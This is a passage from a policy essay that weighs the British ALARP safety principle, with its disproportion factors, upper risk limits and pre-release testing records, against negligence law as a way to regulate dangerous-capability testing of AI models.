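| 1 in a million | £16 billion | £160 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £16 million | £160 million |
| 1 in a trillion | £16,000 | £160,000 |

Nobody can tell these three probabilities apart, yet moving down one row has a hundred times the effect of changing the factor from 10 to 1. The £2 million figure is also doubtful, because it was never meant to price the end of humanity and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

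A finite figure at least lets testing end. Suppose there is a 1 in a million chance that the model has such an ability, and each round of testing costs £1 million and has a 50% chance of finding the ability if it exists. The developer would have to run 13 rounds at a disproportion factor of 1 and 17 at a factor of 10. But if no round could detect 1% of these abilities, £160 million of expected harm would remain however often the developer repeated the test.

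The other possibility is to put the catastrophe above the upper limit, where cost cannot justify accepting the risk. Someone then has to choose the limit. HSE's limit for members of the public, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, is clearly too high here, because if everyone on Earth faced that risk from a single cause, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year.

Some regulators set stricter limits for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear rule, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The rule allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in a billion for one that kills a thousand. For 8 billion deaths, it would require a chance below 1 in 10²². No developer could show that a model's risk is that low, so the rule would ban every advanced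 model. Setting a looser limit would be a political decision about how much risk of catastrophe to accept.

ALARP therefore moves the problem to the upper band without solving it. That may be an improvement, because governments have more right than companies to make the decision. Testers can't observe a probability of 1 in 10²². The limit would be easier to apply if it described an ability they can look for, such as giving a novice most of the help needed to build a particular weapon, and specified the safeguards a company would need before releasing a model with that ability.

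Regulators would also need a way to exclude far-fetched scenarios, or anyone could block any release by describing one. The offshore industry's practice of ignoring hazards without evidence seems a sensible starting point, but evidence about AI changes quickly, so regulators would need to review the excluded scenarios regularly.

### Private costs and careless rivals

Fraser and Bello y Villarino observe that commercial AI developers have an interest in settling uncertainties in whatever way lowers their costs. Developers also know far more about those costs than a regulator does. A regulator can check some claims by asking an outside tester for a quote, and the AI Security Institute has published what some of its own hacking tests cost. A company's claim about what a delay would cost is much harder to check.

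Competition makes this worse, because the rule requires less testing as the race gets fiercer, when most people would want more. In the gpt-oss example, the developer had to run five rounds when each one delayed the release by two weeks at £1 million a week. If a rival is about to launch a similar model and the developer now expects to lose £20 million a week, each round costs about £40 million and the developer has to run only one.

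A regulator could refuse to count customers lost to a rival as a cost. HSE already lets companies leave out gains that depend on the market when they add up the savings from a safety measure, so leaving out losses that depend on the market would be consistent. But ONR accepts lost profit as a cost when a power station shuts down to fit a part, and developers would cite that.

Competition can also lower standards. In January 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, a decision that Fraser and Bello y Villarino attribute purely to competition from OpenAI. If the law requires only what leading companies normally do, such a decision can lower the requirement for all of them. Under ALARP, a rival's carelessness doesn't make a test more expensive or less likely to find something.

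A dangerous-capability test can look less useful when other companies' models offer the same help, because holding back one model then prevents little harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A regulator can tell the companies it controls to ignore this argument. It can also keep untested foreign products off the domestic market, but it can't stop a developer abroad from publishing a model for anyone to download. That part of the objection has no good answer without an international agreement.

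### Acting before anyone is hurt

Safety prosecutions usually follow an accident, and a fine would do little to make up for an engineered pandemic. But British regulators can legally act earlier. Exposing people to a risk is itself an offence under section 3, and inspectors can order a company to stop dangerous work before anyone is injured.

Enforcement would be difficult in practice because inspectors have to know about the danger. They can see that a building site lacks a guard rail, but nobody outside an AI company can see which tests it has skipped. The regulator would therefore need the developer's testing record before release, as HSE did with offshore safety cases.

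Reviewing that record takes time, and a review lasting several months would be a heavier burden for an AI model, which may be obsolete within a year, than for an oil platform, which operates for decades. The through-life approach of Feakins and colleagues would help, because a regulator that had followed the hazard list during training would have less to read at the end.

A permission scheme is easiest to defend for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them. If a company runs a model on its own servers, the regulator could allow the release and order more tests later.

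### Would reasonable care be enough?

The law of negligence already requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Fraser and Bello y Villarino list four things that courts in common-law countries consider: the likelihood of harm, its severity, the cost of precautions and their effect on the usefulness of the activity. Driving at 5 km/h, for example, would prevent many road accidents but leave little point in driving.

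In negligence cases, courts rarely calculate costs and benefits. They try to avoid an obvious disproportion in either direction, without ALARP's deliberate tilt towards safety. Suppose a test costs £300,000 and has an expected benefit of £200,000. A developer taking reasonable care could probably skip it, while ALARP with a factor of 3 would require it. The difference is smaller in practice because, as Gilles found, English judges often leave some margin for safety in negligence too.

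The disproportion factor may also matter less for testing than for other precautions. In the main gpt-oss example, raising the factor from 1 to 3 added only one round of testing. ALARP and negligence differ more in who has to prove what, and when. Someone suing for negligence must show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. That probably means showing that the missing test would have found the dangerous capability, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

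A company also can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer worth £10 billion creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing £500 billion of harm. The expected harm is £500 million, but the developer's own expected loss is at most £10 million. If it cares only about being sued, it will spend no more than £10 million to prevent the harm, even if courts apply the standard of care perfectly. An ALARP duty would start from the full £500 million.

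Negligence does have the advantage of taking into account what the public loses through a precaution. If a month of testing delays a model that would help doctors diagnose patients, some patients are worse off. The British calculation includes the developer's lost profit but has no obvious way to include the harm to those patients. Fingleton wanted to fill a similar gap in nuclear regulation. A regulator could do so for AI by letting developers count such losses when they can show who would be harmed by the delay and why existing models couldn't help those people in the meantime.
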